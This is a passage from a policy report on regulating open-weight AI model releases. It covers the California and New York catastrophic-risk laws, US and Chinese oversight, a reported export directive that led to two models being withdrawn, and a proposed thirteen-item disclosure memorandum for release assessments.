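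California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. According to Anterola and colleagues, both require companies to address catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Neither law bans open weights or sets a lower threshold for them. SB 53 mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents.

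SB 53 applies its $1 billion threshold to a single incident, so it would treat the two parts of the invented example differently. The extra $2.28 billion a year would probably fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, since it comes from many smaller crimes. A 0.19-point increase in the chance of a $200 billion disaster could fall within it. The definition also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't discount its own model's dangerous answers on the grounds that a rival's open-weight model gives similar ones.

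Federal oversight of AI in the United States is mostly voluntary and focuses on closed models. In August 2026 The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework reviewed certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but apparently did not cover open ones. Axios reported the same month that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. American policy otherwise favours open models, and Commey notes that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models and wider access to computing power.

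The government has acted more forcefully against two closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a Commerce Department directive of 12 June that required a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide, including any hospitals and security teams that relied on them. An assessor who counts the ability to withdraw a closed model as a benefit should also count the harm a sudden withdrawal can do to its users.

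China's rules have a similar limit. According to Commey, they impose duties on companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public, including security assessments for some services, but they give the authorities no power to recall copies held abroad. For an open-weight release, all of these rules must have most of their effect before publication. Few of them require the developer to show the evidence behind its decision.

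### What an assessment should disclose

Commey proposes that developers write a release memorandum that outsiders can later check against events. The list below combines the memorandum's contents with the inputs that determine the result.

1. **The decision.** The release conditions compared, including vetted access and private copies for defenders, and the period the estimate covers.
2. **The baselines.** The named models and tools that attackers already have, the date of the comparison, and the result against each baseline, with a running total since a fixed date.
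3. **The groups.** Baseline harm, uplift and effective access for each group of attackers under each release condition, and whether each figure comes from measurement, expert opinion or a guess.
4. **The worst-case tests.** What the testers spent, which tools they used, which rival models they trained in the same way, and what they left untried.
5. **The safeguards.** How often the shipped model refuses, how long its safeguards should last, and the added harm if a copy without them appears at once.
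6. **The substitutes.** How long each group would otherwise wait for an equal model, and what happens to the result if none appears.
7. **The defenders.** Who would use the weights, how quickly they would repair systems, and how much harm they would have to prevent for the release to break even.
8. **The disasters.** Their possible size, and the increase in probability that would reverse the decision.
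9. **The sensitivity.** The range for each input, who chose it, and which inputs reverse the answer alone or together.
10. **The omissions.** Effects left out of the total, such as loss of control and concentration of power, and how large they would have to be to matter.
11. **The delay.** What the developer hoped to learn, what the partners found, what it changed, and which results would have stopped the release.
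12. **The interests.** Who carried out and paid for the assessment, who made the decision, and what they stood to gain.
13. **The review.** Events that would reopen the assessment, such as a new rival model, a large fall in running costs or a popular copy without safeguards, and whom the developer would warn, since it can't recall the weights.
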